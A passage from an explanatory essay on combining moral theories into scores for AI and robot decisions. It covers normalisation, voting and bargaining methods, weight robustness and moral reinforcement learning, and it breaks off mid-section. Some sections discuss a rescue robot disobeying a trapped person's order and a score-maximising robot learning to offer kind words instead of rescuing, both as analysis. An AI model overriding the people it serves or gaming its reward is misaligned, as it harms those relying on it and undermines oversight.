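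Stefan Riedener (2020) starts from judgments about what to do when in doubt. He adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about how a society should combine its members' preferences, putting moral theories in the place of people. The theorem applies if someone's overall judgments meet the conditions of expected utility theory and she never ranks one option below another when it is better on one theory and no worse on any. Her judgments then correspond to a sum of the theories' values, and the exchange rates between theories follow from her judgments. If she has equal credence in virtue ethics and consequentialism and judges Scenarios 2 and 3 equally good choices for the robot, one point of character must have the same stakes as two points of outcomes. If she makes the same judgment with a credence of 0.2 in virtue ethics and 0.8 in consequentialism, one point of character must have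 the same stakes as eight points of outcomes.

Gustafsson replies that many different sets of judgments satisfy the conditions, each with its own exchange rates, and that the choice between them seems arbitrary. *Moral Uncertainty* raises a different objection to a similar idea of Ross's. In its example, Kate thinks that Peter Singer is probably wrong about our duties to the poor, but that she should give generously in case he is right, because she can see that a great deal would then be at stake. Her judgment about what to do depends on a comparison of stakes, so it cannot make that comparison true. Riedener's result, like the theorem that gave Ana her weights, cannot show that the judgments it starts from are correct.

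### Equal influence for every theory

If nobody can discover the exchange rates, a programmer could set them with a normalisation rule. Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that each theory's best available option should count as equally good, and each theory's worst as equally bad. This is range normalisation, the same calculation as the min-max method for composite indices. Lockhart compared it to giving every voter one vote regardless of how strongly they feel.

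Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that normalising moral theories by their range over all possible options does not give them equal votes. In their example, an absolutist theory divides options into forbidden and permitted, and forbids lying. A utilitarian theory ranks options on a scale from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. Normalising makes telling one lie as bad as moving from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. A woman with 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in the absolutist theory would then have to tell a murderer the truth about where her family is hiding.

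One recommended method, variance normalisation, rescales each theory so that its ratings have the same variance. Suppose there are 100 options. An absolutist forbids half of them, while a utilitarian rates 98 as equally middling, one as a triumph and one as a catastrophe. After rescaling, breaking the absolutist's rule lowers an option's rating by two standard deviations, while going from the triumph to the catastrophe lowers it by about 14. Range normalisation would make these two drops equal.

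In the formal argument, each theory's ratings are the coordinates of a point, with one coordinate for each option. In the rescue, the character ratings give the point (4, 5, 4) and the outcome ratings give (3, 3, 5). A theory that is indifferent between the options would rate all three the same and so have no influence on the choice. For the character ratings, the nearest point with equal coordinates is (4.33, 4.33, 4.33), at a distance of 0.82. For the outcome ratings, the distance is 1.63, so the raw ratings give consequentialism twice as much influence. The distance is always proportional to the standard deviation, so giving all theories the same variance gives them the same influence.

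This result depends on measuring distance in the ordinary way. If we measure only along the coordinate with the largest gap, the same argument leads back to range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also argue from voting power. They imagine adding a tiny amount of credence to a theory and ask how much we should expect this to improve decisions by that theory's own standards. Under certain assumptions about which theories and options are likely, the expected improvement is the same for every theory only if their variances are equal. They tentatively prefer variance normalisation because it is the only method that both arguments support.

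Equal influence may not be the right aim. We can't be unfair to theories as we can to people, and a theory that implies little is at stake in a decision should perhaps have little influence on it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories really compare.

*Moral Uncertainty* argues against comparing what is at stake on different moral theories by equalising the ranges of their scores. Suppose that one view counts only humans and another also counts animals. A world of 100 people is worth 100 on both, but adding 800 animals raises its value to 500 on the second view. Equalising the ranges rescales that 500 to 100, so the 100 people are worth only 20 on the second view. Anybody who came to care about animals would have to conclude that people mattered a fifth as much as before, which seems wrong. The rule might still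 be useful as a compromise when no real comparison exists, but the exchange rates would then come from the compromise and not from the theories.

### How another option can reverse the ranking

At equal credences, variance normalisation gives the two leading plans in the rescue exactly the same score. The standard deviation is 0.471 for the character ratings (4, 5 and 4) and 0.943 for the outcome ratings (3, 3 and 5). Scenario 2, in which the robot obeys, leads by one point on character, or 1/0.471 = 2.12 standard deviations. Scenario 3, in which it searches on, leads by two points on outcomes, or 2/0.943 = 2.12 standard deviations. The deed ratings are all 4, so normalising them would mean dividing by a standard deviation of zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such ratings unchanged, since they cannot affect the choice.

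As with min-max rescaling, a fourth option can affect the ranking even if nobody would choose it, and here it breaks the tie. The robot might stop to prop up a wall with the best intentions, causing the building to fall and kill everybody. Or it might callously walk away, with the same result. It might also have two equally good lamps to search with, which would split Scenario 3 into two identical options.

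| Options | Standard deviation of character | Standard deviation of outcomes | Scenario 2's lead on character | Scenario 3's lead on outcomes | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three scenarios | 0.471 | 0.943 | 2.12 | 2.12 | Tie |
| With the well-meant failure (A = 4, D = 4, C = 1) | 0.433 | 1.414 | 2.31 | 1.41 | Scenario 2 |
| With the callous departure (A = 1, D = 4, C = 1) | 1.500 | 1.414 | 0.67 | 1.41 | Scenario 3 |
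| With a copy of Scenario 3 | 0.433 | 1.000 | 2.31 | 2.00 | Scenario 2 |

The well-meant failure spreads out the outcome ratings, so each point of outcomes counts for less. The callous departure does the same to outcomes but spreads out the character ratings even more. In the last row, Scenario 3 loses because there are two ways of carrying it out. The forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares normalisation methods partly by whether they are unaffected by such duplicates, and Gustafsson agrees that duplicates should make no difference to what a conscientious person does.

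A moral verdict can reasonably depend on which options are available. Saving one drowning person may be admirable if only one is within reach, but wrong if you could just as easily save two, because the extra option changes what a moral theory implies about saving one. In the table, however, the ratings of Scenarios 2 and 3 stay the same, as do the credences. Only the exchange rate between the two theories changes, and there is no moral reason for it to change.

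If walking away rates 1 for character, the step from 4 to 5 is small by the standards of virtue ethics. A defender could say that the extra option provides this information, but the step was equally small before walking away became possible. This is a reason to normalise over a wide range of situations, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer, instead of over the options at hand. Normalising within each choice can also produce the same cycles as majority voting. With only two options, it gives every theory that ranks one above the other the same gap between them, so the credences work like votes.

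Suppose that over all the situations the robot might face, character has a standard deviation of 0.8 and outcomes one of 1.2. Scenario 3 then wins by 1.67 to 1.25, whichever other options are available. The exchange rate now depends on which situations the programmer includes and how likely she thinks they are. A robot built for great disasters would face more varied outcomes. If their standard deviation were 1.8, saving the same two people would count for less, and Scenario 2 would win by 1.25 to 1.11.

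Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the likelihoods from the decision-maker's fundamental prior credences, roughly those she would have before seeing any evidence, so that the exchange rate doesn't shift as she learns. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what she ought to do today depends on those prior credences. He adds that variance over all possible options may be undefined for total utilitarianism, which puts no upper limit on how good an outcome can be.

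### Acting on the most likely theory

Sceptics about intertheoretic comparison can avoid exchange rates. In 2014, Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory, the rule that people should follow whichever moral theory they find most credible. With credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the programmer would follow consequentialism and choose Scenario 3.

Critics object that the rule ignores the stakes. It tells the diner to order the chicken because the diner thinks animals probably have no rights. Gustafsson replies that calling the stakes higher under one theory than another presupposes the comparison between theories that sceptics reject. Another worry is that a favourite theory can lose its place if it is divided into narrower ones. If the 0.4 for consequentialism consists of 0.2 for utilitarianism and 0.2 for prioritarianism, the programmer's favourites become deontology and virtue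 ethics. Gustafsson and Torpman suggest treating theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice where they differ.

Gustafsson has since found an objection to his own rule that doesn't compare stakes between theories. Suppose you give two theories equal credence and know that a new argument will soon raise your credence in one of them to 0.6, though you don't know which. You will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky option, worth 5 on the theory that gains credence and 1 on the other.

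Under My Favourite Theory, you take the risky option whatever the argument turns out to be. If Theory 1 is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument favours Theory 1, so the expected value of this plan on Theory 1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. It is also 3.4 on Theory 2. Always choosing the safe option gives 4 on both theories, so the risky plan is worse whichever theory is true.

Normalising by range or variance separately for each choice has the same defect. Maximising expected choiceworthiness with a fixed exchange rate avoids it, because no exchange rate leads you to take the risky option both times. If a unit on Theory 2 is worth less than half a unit on Theory 1, you take the risky option only when the argument favours Theory 1. If it is worth more than two units, you do so only when the argument favours Theory 2. In between, you always take the safe option.

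Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness may still be the best approach, even if its exchange rates are arbitrary. This is a reason to pick some weights for a composite moral score and keep them, but not to prefer any particular weights, because the argument applies equally to every exchange rate.

### Points, bargains and parliaments

If theories only rank the options, *Moral Uncertainty* recommends Borda scoring weighted by credence. Each theory gives an option points based on its rank, and the option's score is the sum of those points, each multiplied by the credence in that theory. If an option's points are the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give scores of 0.5 for Scenario 3, 0.2 for Scenario 2 and −0.7 for Scenario 1.

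The book defends Borda scoring partly on the ground that becoming more confident in a theory should never make the chosen option worse by that theory's standards. Borda scoring meets this condition, and several other voting methods do not. But when theories provide more than a ranking, Borda scoring ignores the extra information. Suppose options X, Y and Z are worth 10, 9 and 0 on one theory, and 0, 90 and 100 on another. At equal credences Borda scoring ties all three, although Y is nearly the best on both theories. Range normalisation puts Y ahead of both by 9 to 5. Borda scores also depend on which options are available, and they recommend the risky plan in Gustafsson's example.

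Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored treating moral theories as parties to a bargain. John Nash's bargaining solution multiplies the parties' gains over what they would get if negotiations failed, and picks the agreement with the largest product. We can account for credences by raising each theory's gain to the power of our credence in that theory. Changing the unit in which a theory measures value multiplies every product by the same number, which leaves the chosen agreement unchanged, so the theories don't need a common unit.

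Suppose the robot falls back on Scenario 1 if bargaining fails, and can also choose at random. Deontology doesn't affect the choice because its ratings are all equal. If the robot picks Scenario 2 with probability q and Scenario 3 otherwise, the expected gain is q points on character and 2(1 − q) points on outcomes. With equal credences, the product of the two gains is largest when q is one half, so the robot tosses a coin. With credences of 0.3 for virtue ethics and 0.4 for consequentialism, it should pick Scenario 2 with probability 3/7.

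The result of the bargain depends heavily on the fallback. If the robot would otherwise walk away and leave everybody to die, Scenario 2 gains four points on character and two on outcomes, while Scenario 3 gains three on character and four on outcomes. At equal credences, the products of these gains are 8 and 12. Mixing the two scenarios doesn't improve on 12, so the robot should keep searching.

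Exchange rates also remain. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, points out that any agreement that cannot be improved for one party without harming another also maximises some weighted sum. For the coin toss, character must have exactly twice the weight of outcomes in that sum, because Scenarios 2 and 3 tie only at that ratio. The post adds that a normalisation cannot both yield such agreements and ignore irrelevant options unless a single theory dictates the result.

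Toby Ord has developed the idea of a moral parliament, in which delegates for each theory debate and vote. They believe that each proposal's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives both small and large parties a reason to negotiate. Negotiation can also produce options that nobody had listed. In the rescue, the delegates might agree that the robot should tell the trapped person how many others could be alive and ask again for permission to search.

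*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes a moral parliament with language models as delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer to a moral question, and the others revise it in turn. In the paper's example, twenty castaways must share limited food. The deontologist first proposes equal shares. After two rounds of revision, the proposal is to share food according to need, with a duty to be honest about how much one needs.

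Each delegate rates every revised answer from 0 to 1 for agreement with its theory. To pick the final answer, the program multiplies each rating by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. This fixes the exchange rate between theories, so at equal credence a fall from 1 to 0 counts the same on every theory. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only this rating stage. Its error was 57.3 per cent lower than that of a single model asked for one overall rating, but the delegates' instructions included worked examples and the single model's did not, so the examples may account for some or all of the improvement.

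## What holds whatever the weights

Some scenarios can be ranked without choosing weights. In the rescue, the ratings for character, deed and outcomes are 4, 4 and 3 for Scenario 1; 5, 4 and 3 for Scenario 2, where the robot obeys; and 4, 4 and 5 for Scenario 3, where it keeps searching. Scenarios 2 and 3 each dominate Scenario 1, because each is at least as good on every component and better on one. Both therefore score higher than Scenario 1 under any set of positive weights.

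*Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) proves that one option scores at least as high as another under all possible weights exactly when it is at least as good on every component, a relation called dominance. If an option is nowhere worse, no weights can make its total lower. If it is worse on even one component, its total is lower when that component has all the weight. Dominance also holds after any re-scoring that preserves order, even a different one for each component, so it doesn't require the common unit that a weighted sum does.

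How often dominance settles a comparison depends on how similar the components' rankings are. Foster and colleagues compared all pairs of the 177 countries in the Human Development Index for 2004 and found that 69.7 per cent of the comparisons held at all weights. Among the top ten countries, only four of the 45 comparisons did. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, connect the number of such comparisons with Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two rankings are. With two components and no ties, tau is the share of pairs that both components put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 therefore means 70 per cent of comparisons hold whatever the weights.

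If the components were unrelated, one of two options would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three components, and about one time in a million with 21, the number of sub-criteria in *EEFA*. A robot's hard choices are probably more like comparisons among the top countries in the development index than comparisons across the whole index. Once a programmer has removed every dominated option, the order of any two remaining options depends on the weights, unless their ratings are identical.

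### Two thirds of the weights

Scenario 2 beats Scenario 3 when character has more than twice the weight of outcomes. The weights that meet this condition can be shown as part of a triangle in which each point is a set of weights that sum to one and each corner gives all the weight to one component. The two scenarios tie along a straight line from the deed corner to the point on the opposite side where character has two thirds of the weight and outcomes one third.

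That line cuts the triangle into two parts of equal height, measured from the deed corner, so their areas are proportional to their bases. The base on the character side is one third of the edge, and the base on the outcome side is two thirds. Weights drawn uniformly at random from the whole triangle therefore put Scenario 3 first two thirds of the time.

Drawing the weights evenly is a choice, though. A programmer could instead draw three separate numbers between 0 and 1 and divide each by their total. Scenario 2 then wins when the number for outcomes is less than half the number for character. This happens a quarter of the time, so Scenario 3's share rises to three quarters.

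The rating scale matters even more. Suppose Scenario 2 leads by a points on character and Scenario 3 leads by c points on outcomes. If the weights are drawn uniformly at random, Scenario 3 scores higher in a fraction c/(a + c) of draws.

| How outcomes are rated | Scenario 2's lead on character | Scenario 3's lead on outcomes | Share of weights for Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ratings | 1 | 2 | 67% |
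| Percentage of victims saved | 1 | 50 | 98% |
| 1 to 5, where 5 means forty people saved | 1 | 0.2 | 17% |

So the two thirds is not the probability that continuing to search is better, unless we have a reason to think every point in this particular triangle is equally likely to be the right one.

### Agreeing on a range

People who cannot agree on weights may still agree on limits. Amartya Sen worked out in 1970 how to draw conclusions from such partial agreement. He was comparing the total welfare of societies when nobody knows exactly how one person's happiness compares with another's. Each admissible way of comparing people gives a ranking, and Sen accepted only what all these rankings have in common. Foster and colleagues apply the same idea to weights. For a set W of admissible weights,

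x ranks at least as high as y exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ ≥ w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ for every w in W

If limits on the weights define W, only its corners need checking, because the difference between two weighted sums is always lowest at a corner. Suppose everybody agrees that each component should have at least a quarter of the total weight. Character can then have at most a half, with a quarter each for the deed and outcomes. Scenarios 2 and 3 tie at that corner, and Scenario 3 wins everywhere else in W. People with different views could accept this conclusion, provided they also accept the rating scale.

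Foster and colleagues also measure how much doubt about the weights a comparison can withstand. Let G be the winner's lead under the initial weights, and L the largest lead its rival can have under any weights. If the rival can never lead, the robustness is 1. Otherwise it is

r = G / (G + L)

Robustness is the largest fraction of the weight that critics could redistribute as they like without reversing the order. Under the published weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, Scenario 3 leads by 0.5. Scenario 2 can lead by at most 1, when character has all the weight. The robustness is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. If critics move a third of every weight to character, its weight rises to 0.53, the other two fall to 0.2 and 0.27, and the scenarios tie.

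The size of a lead in the score is a poor guide to its robustness. In the 2004 development index, Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia was ahead on all three components, so its lead had a robustness of 100 per cent. Ireland trailed Canada on health, and its lead had a robustness of only 14.3 per cent. Whether a country has improved over time can also depend on the weights. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* found that more than two thirds of countries' improvements on the index between 1980 and 2013 did not hold under all the alternative weights it selected.

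Iñaki Permanyer suggested in 2011 that analysts also report the proportion of admissible weights that favour each option. In *Robust multidimensional welfare comparisons*, Athanassoglou (2013) objected that Permanyer did not explain how to calculate these proportions, and supplied a formula. The proportion favouring x over y is the volume of admissible weights under which x scores higher, divided by the volume of all admissible weights. In the rescue, Scenario 3 wins under all admissible weights if critics may redistribute up to a third of the published weights. It wins under 92 per cent if they may redistribute up to half, and under 67 per cent if they may redistribute everything.

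Athanassoglou treats each set of weights as a voter and looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings of pairs, a method called Kemeny aggregation. He applies it to the development index and to an index of the rule of law. For the rescue, with all weights admissible, the method ranks Scenario 3 first and Scenario 1 last. But it is not obvious why sets of weights should have votes. If someone thinks character matters three times as much as outcomes, the fact that most other sets of weights give a different ranking doesn't show that they are wrong, particularly if nobody holds the views those weights represent.

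Stochastic multi-attribute acceptability analysis, which the Finnish researchers Risto Lahdelma and Pekka Salminen helped to develop, extends these shares from pairs to whole rankings. A computer draws thousands of sets of weights and ranks the options under each. An option's acceptability for a given place is

b = volume of weights that put the option in that place / volume of all weights

With an even draw of weights, Scenario 3 has a first-place acceptability of two thirds, Scenario 2 of one third and Scenario 1 of zero. Greco, Matarazzo and Torrisi (2017) used the method in *Stochastic multi-attribute acceptability analysis (SMAA)* to rank Italian regions on several dimensions. They found a wider gap between north and south than gross domestic product alone shows, though some southern regions generally did better than the rest of the south.

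*Stochastic Multiattribute Acceptability Analysis* (Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of that study, presents the range of weights as a way to explore how individual preferences differ, instead of assuming an average person with fixed weights. This makes the meaning of the shares clearer, but it is also a reason not to draw weights evenly. If most Italians cared mainly about jobs, the computer should mostly draw weights that favour jobs.

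### A compromise that no weights select

All these methods assume that the right choice ranks first under some set of weights, but that assumption can fail. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, describes a care robot looking after Mr Johnson, who has severe cognitive impairment and is physically resisting essential treatment, endangering himself and others. The robot gives him just enough sedation to relieve acute distress, guides him gently and reassures him, rather than sedating him heavily or leaving him alone.

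Suppose a programmer rates the options on respect for Mr Johnson's wishes and on safety. Leaving him alone gets (1, 0), heavy sedation gets (0, 1) and the gentle response gets (0.4, 0.4). Neither extreme dominates the gentle response, since each is worse on one component. But if the weights sum to one, the gentle response always scores 0.4. With a weight of w on respect, the extremes score w and 1 − w, and the larger of these is at least 0.5, so one of the extremes always wins.

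On a graph with respect along the bottom and safety up the side, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. The option with the highest score is the last one this line touches as it moves outwards. Changing the weights tilts the line but keeps it straight. The gentle response lies below the straight line joining the two extremes, so at least one extreme scores higher whatever the weights. A compromise rated (0.6, 0.6) would lie above that joining line, and would win whenever both weights were between 0.4 and 0.6.

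Rules that are not weighted sums of these ratings can select the gentle response:

| Rule | Leave alone (1, 0) | Heavy sedation (0, 1) | Gentle response (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum rating | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Highest geometric mean, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Highest sum of square roots | 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Shortest distance from the ideal point (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

The third rule still adds the ratings, but takes their square roots first. This turns 0.4 into 0.63, which moves the compromise in front of the line. If 0.4 means only "partly respected", the programmer could have written 0.63 instead, and equal weights would have selected the gentle response. So anyone who thinks the gentle response is best can either reject adding the ratings or argue that the original ratings undervalued partial success.

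One argument for the extremes is that a robot choosing between them by tossing a fair coin would average 0.5 on each component, which is more than the compromise's 0.4. But Mr Johnson would still end up either heavily sedated or without treatment. If it matters that neither value is wholly sacrificed in his case, a guaranteed compromise has an advantage that average ratings don't measure.

Doubt about the weights can also favour a compromise. Foster and colleagues discuss a criterion from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which judges each option by its lowest score under any admissible weights. When all weights are admissible, that score is the option's lowest rating, so a cautious programmer would pick the gentle response even though every set of weights rejects it. However, the criterion can overlook dominance. It treats scenarios 1 and 2 as equal because both have a lowest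 rating of 3, so the programmer would have to remove dominated options first.

### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

So far the obstacle has been that nobody knows which weights are right, but some philosophers think no weights are right. Yaacov draws on Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, loyalty and justice are all objectively important but have no common measure. When these values conflict, Yaacov argues, people choose without full conviction because the rejected option keeps real moral force, not because they don't know which option is best. He compares the result to a boxing match won on points rather than by a knockout.

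The best-known argument that some options have no exact exchange rate uses small improvements. Joseph Raz and Ronald de Sousa both gave versions of it. Ana was sure that saving 12 people would not justify amputating without consent and that saving 30 would, but she couldn't find a number at which amputating and refraining were equally good. Suppose that at 20 she judges neither to be better. If they were exactly equal, amputating to save 21 would be better than refraining, and Ana doesn't think it would be. So at 20, amputating is neither better nor worse than refraining, nor equally good.

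A weighted sum with a fixed weight for consent cannot reproduce this. If the two options tie at 20, refraining must score higher at 19 and amputating must score higher at 21.

Defenders of the score can reply that Ana merely doesn't know which option is better. Someone lifting two heavy suitcases may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after slipping a coin into one of them, though each has an exact weight. This reply works if Ana has simply failed to reach a judgment. The argument against the score requires that she judge, after considering everything relevant, that neither option is better, and it is hard for her to be sure that she has done this.

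Ruth Chang argued in 2002 that such options are still comparable. Amputating to save 12 people is worse than refraining, so those two options can be compared. If the number saved then rises one person at a time, each step is a small improvement in only one respect, and Chang finds it implausible that such a step could make comparable options incomparable. If no step does, the options are still comparable when amputating would save 20, though none of the three usual relations holds. Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Critics point out that similar reasoning leads to the paradox of the heap, in which a single grain counts as a heap because taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else.

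John Broome argued in 1997 that the middle zone is vague. Between 12 and 30, it would be neither true nor false that amputating is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. He started from the zone's edges, which look blurred because no particular number of survivors seems to be the first at which amputating stops being worse. Suppose it were plainly false throughout the zone that either option is better. At a blurred edge, it would then be false that amputating is better but not quite false that refraining is. Broome thought this difference enough to make refraining better, which would put the case outside the zone. So either the zone has sharp edges, which he found hard to believe, or it is vague throughout. Erik Carlson, among others, denies that such a difference is enough.

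These views differ on what goes wrong when a score switches from one option to the other at 20 survivors. If Ana is merely ignorant, the score may be correct, and more thought might confirm it. If Chang is right, the score is wrong throughout the zone, because it ranks one option higher at 19 and the other at 21, with an exact tie at 20, when the options are on a par at all three. Counting more results as ties would not help, because one more survivor would break a tie.

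If Broome is right, the score draws a line where several other lines would have been equally acceptable, as a law does when it sets the age of adulthood at 18. On a common theory of vagueness, a claim is true only if it holds wherever one draws the line within acceptable limits. This leads back to Sen's method, which uses a set of admissible weightings instead of a single one. If these weightings put the turning point at different places between 13 and 30, they give conflicting results for Ana's case at 20 and still do at 21, as the small-improvement argument requires. But the set also has sharp limits, and Ana may be no surer that a weighting with a turning point of 13 belongs in it than she was about the original weights.

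### Profiles, vetoes and thresholds

A designer who accepts any of this can keep the components separate. The simplest format is a profile that lists each option's ratings and leaves out dominated options. For the rescue, it would show 5, 4, 3 for one option and 4, 4, 5 for the other, so an overseer could see that the choice is between obedience and saving two more lives.

The outranking methods that Bernard Roy developed from the 1960s go further by adding a veto. One option outranks another if the components on which it is at least as good have enough of the total weight and it is not too far behind on any single component. Suppose the weights are equal and 60 per cent is enough. Scenario 2 is at least as good as Scenario 3 on character and the deed, and Scenario 3 is at least as good on the deed and outcomes. Each has two thirds of the weight, so they outrank each other. If a deficit of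 two points on outcomes triggers a veto, only Scenario 3 outranks the other. If the programmer instead requires 70 per cent of the weight, neither outranks the other, and they are treated as incomparable. Roy's weights work like votes rather than exchange rates, but the verdict still depends on the numbers chosen for the majority and the veto.

A threshold rule accepts every option that reaches a minimum rating on every component. The well-meant atrocity, rated 5, 1 and 5, fails any threshold above 1, however much good it does. A threshold of 3 admits all three rescue scenarios, and removing the dominated one leaves Scenarios 2 and 3. A threshold of 4 leaves only Scenario 3, so the programmer's choice of threshold matters as much as a choice of weight would.

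Yaacov's framework sets a threshold and allows several acceptable decisions above it. The threshold applies to arguments, not ratings. A system built on language models would learn moral theories from philosophical texts, along with cases in which following a theory leads to an indefensible act, such as killing one patient to give organs to five others. It would then exclude arguments of that kind. Above the threshold, communities could set different priorities. One with little crime, for instance, could value privacy more than security.

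When acceptable considerations conflict, the system first looks for a way to satisfy all of them, whereas a weighted sum only ranks the options it is given. In Yaacov's example, one patient wants a breeze and another can't stand the cold, so a robot nurse puts a quiet fan near the first and leaves the window shut. If the system can't satisfy every consideration, it tries a compromise, or compensation that fully makes up for the loss.

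The framework is a conceptual sketch, and Yaacov reports no tests of it. It also still relies on weights at two points. First, if the system finds no solution of these kinds, it compares the reasons and acts on the strongest set. Second, the threshold itself balances rules against outcomes. Yaacov rules out killing one person to give organs to five others, but also rules out refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million in a runaway-trolley case. The two cases differ in more than numbers, but the number of lives must begin to matter somewhere between five and a million, and he does not say where.

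### Choosing from what is left

The obvious objection to all these formats is that a machine must still act. Waiting in a collapsing building is also a choice, and probably the worst one, so if Scenarios 2 and 3 are both acceptable, the robot needs some way to choose between them.

Picking one of two acceptable options does not commit the robot's designer to claiming that it is better. But a designer who programs the robot always to keep searching when both options are acceptable has chosen a policy, and in cases like this one the robot will behave exactly as if outcomes weighed more than half as much as character. The designer then owes people a reason for the policy, even if no reason could show that it was the only acceptable one. Tossing a coin avoids a fixed policy, but two victims might then die in one building while two in another survive, and nobody could give the families a reason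 for the difference. Asking a person is better when there is time, though in Scenario 3 the robot has already asked and then disobeyed.

The robot's choices must also be consistent over time. Suppose that obeying and searching on are on a par, and would still be on a par if obeying went slightly worse. The robot starts to carry the two victims out, switches to searching, then switches back, by which time the unconscious victim has lost more blood. Each switch is between plans that are on a par, yet the robot ends up with a worse version of its original plan. A robot with fixed positive weights would not make both switches, because if searching scored at least as high as the original plan, it would score higher than the worse version. Without fixed weights, the robot needs a further rule, such as never switching to a plan that is worse than one it has already given up.

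A defeated moral claim may also create new duties, such as an apology or compensation, a view Yaacov adopts from Daniel Statman. If the robot keeps searching and saves all four, the trapped person can still complain that it overrode their order and risked their life. They may deserve at least an explanation, even if everybody agreed that searching on scored higher, at 4.4 against 3.9.

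## What happens when an AI system chooses or learns by the score

A robot that picks the plan with the highest composite score will tend to pick one that is rated too high. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the program that rates them is equally likely to score each one half a point too high or half a point too low. The rating of any one plan is right on average, but the top-rated plan is overrated unless all ten errors are downward, which happens about once in a thousand times. Giving the robot more plans to choose from makes an overrated pick even more likely.

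The exchange rates also start to direct effort. Suppose that reassuring the victims raises the rescue robot's character rating by one point every two minutes, and searching raises its outcome rating by one point every eight. Under the published weights of 0.3 for character and 0.4 for outcomes, reassurance adds 0.15 to the score per minute and searching adds 0.05. The robot will therefore reassure people until its character rating can't rise further, even though outcomes have the larger weight. That is sensible if a few minutes of reassurance do that much good. But if the rating depends mostly on kind words, the robot will learn to produce them instead of searching for people still under the rubble.

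### Moral theories as voters

Many systems of this kind use reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) made an early attempt to build such an agent from several moral theories. Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires a common unit for the theories. Ecoffet and Lehman instead tried two voting systems that need no common unit, in which each theory's influence should depend only on its credence.

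In Nash voting, every moral theory has the same budget of votes for a whole run. At each step, each theory casts votes for or against the available actions. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory, takes the action with the highest total and deducts the votes from the budgets. Training adjusts how each theory uses its budget to get better results by that theory's standard.

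The tests took place in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can divert it onto a track where it will hit one person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, and the deontological theory counts only those the agent harms. When there was only one decision to make, each theory cast all its votes for the action it ranked highest, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people the trolley was heading for. When the same budget of votes had to cover two trolleys in a row, the theories began to save votes for the one with higher stakes.

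Another version added a third option, pushing a large man in front of the trolley. Diverting the trolley was now a compromise, since both theories ranked it second whenever more than two people were on the main track. Nash voting never selected it, apart from minor artefacts. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry, though they haven't tested this, that a theory's learned voting strategy might create emergencies that force rival theories to use up their votes.

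The second system, variance voting, replaces tactical votes with the theories' actual ratings, rescaled to equal variance. Under this system, the agent took account of the number of people on the track and found the compromise. But the system failed when the agent was also given a button that causes a doomsday. Neither theory ever favors pressing the button, yet with it present, the agent no longer diverted the trolley in many cases where it had before.

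A simplified calculation with their ratings shows why. The utilitarian theory gives −1 to diverting the trolley, −X to doing nothing and −300 to doomsday, where X is the number of people in the trolley's path. The deontological theory gives −1, 0 and −10, in the same order. Suppose X is equally likely to be 2 or 10, and the agent gives the two theories equal credence. It now faces a trolley heading for ten people. The table shows how far each theory's preferred option leads, in standard deviations.

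| | Utilitarian lead for diverting | Deontological lead for doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the button | 9 / 3.20 = 2.81 | 1 / 0.50 = 2.00 | Divert |
| With the button | 9 / 139.8 = 0.06 | 1 / 4.50 = 0.22 | Do nothing |

Doomsday is so bad by utilitarian standards that nine lives seem negligible in comparison. Nash voting did not have this problem. Both theories rank the doomsday button last, so a programmer could delete it before rescaling, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend that remedy to more complicated cases.

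Unlike a philosopher comparing fixed options, a learning agent changes the variances that set its weights, because what it has learned to do affects which situations it meets. An agent that learns to avoid disasters will meet less variation in the number of lives at stake, so each life will count for more in its later choices. The weights and the behaviour therefore affect each other. In the experiments both stabilised, but Ecoffet and Lehman also constructed a case in which they never can.

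### Fusing five perspectives into a reward

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the moral ratings by hand, which is feasible for a trolley problem but not for a city. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, used a language model to supply them. Their agent first learns an ordinary task, such as driving without collisions. Then, for each situation, a program describes the scene in words and asks GPT-4o-mini what to do. The model answers five times, as a consequentialist, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist (who stresses relationships and empathy) and an advocate of social justice. Each answer divides a total probability of one among the possible actions. The program combines the five answers into a single set of probabilities. The agent's reward for an action is that action's combined probability, minus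 a penalty for departing from what the agent learned first.

The fusion method comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors. It has four steps:

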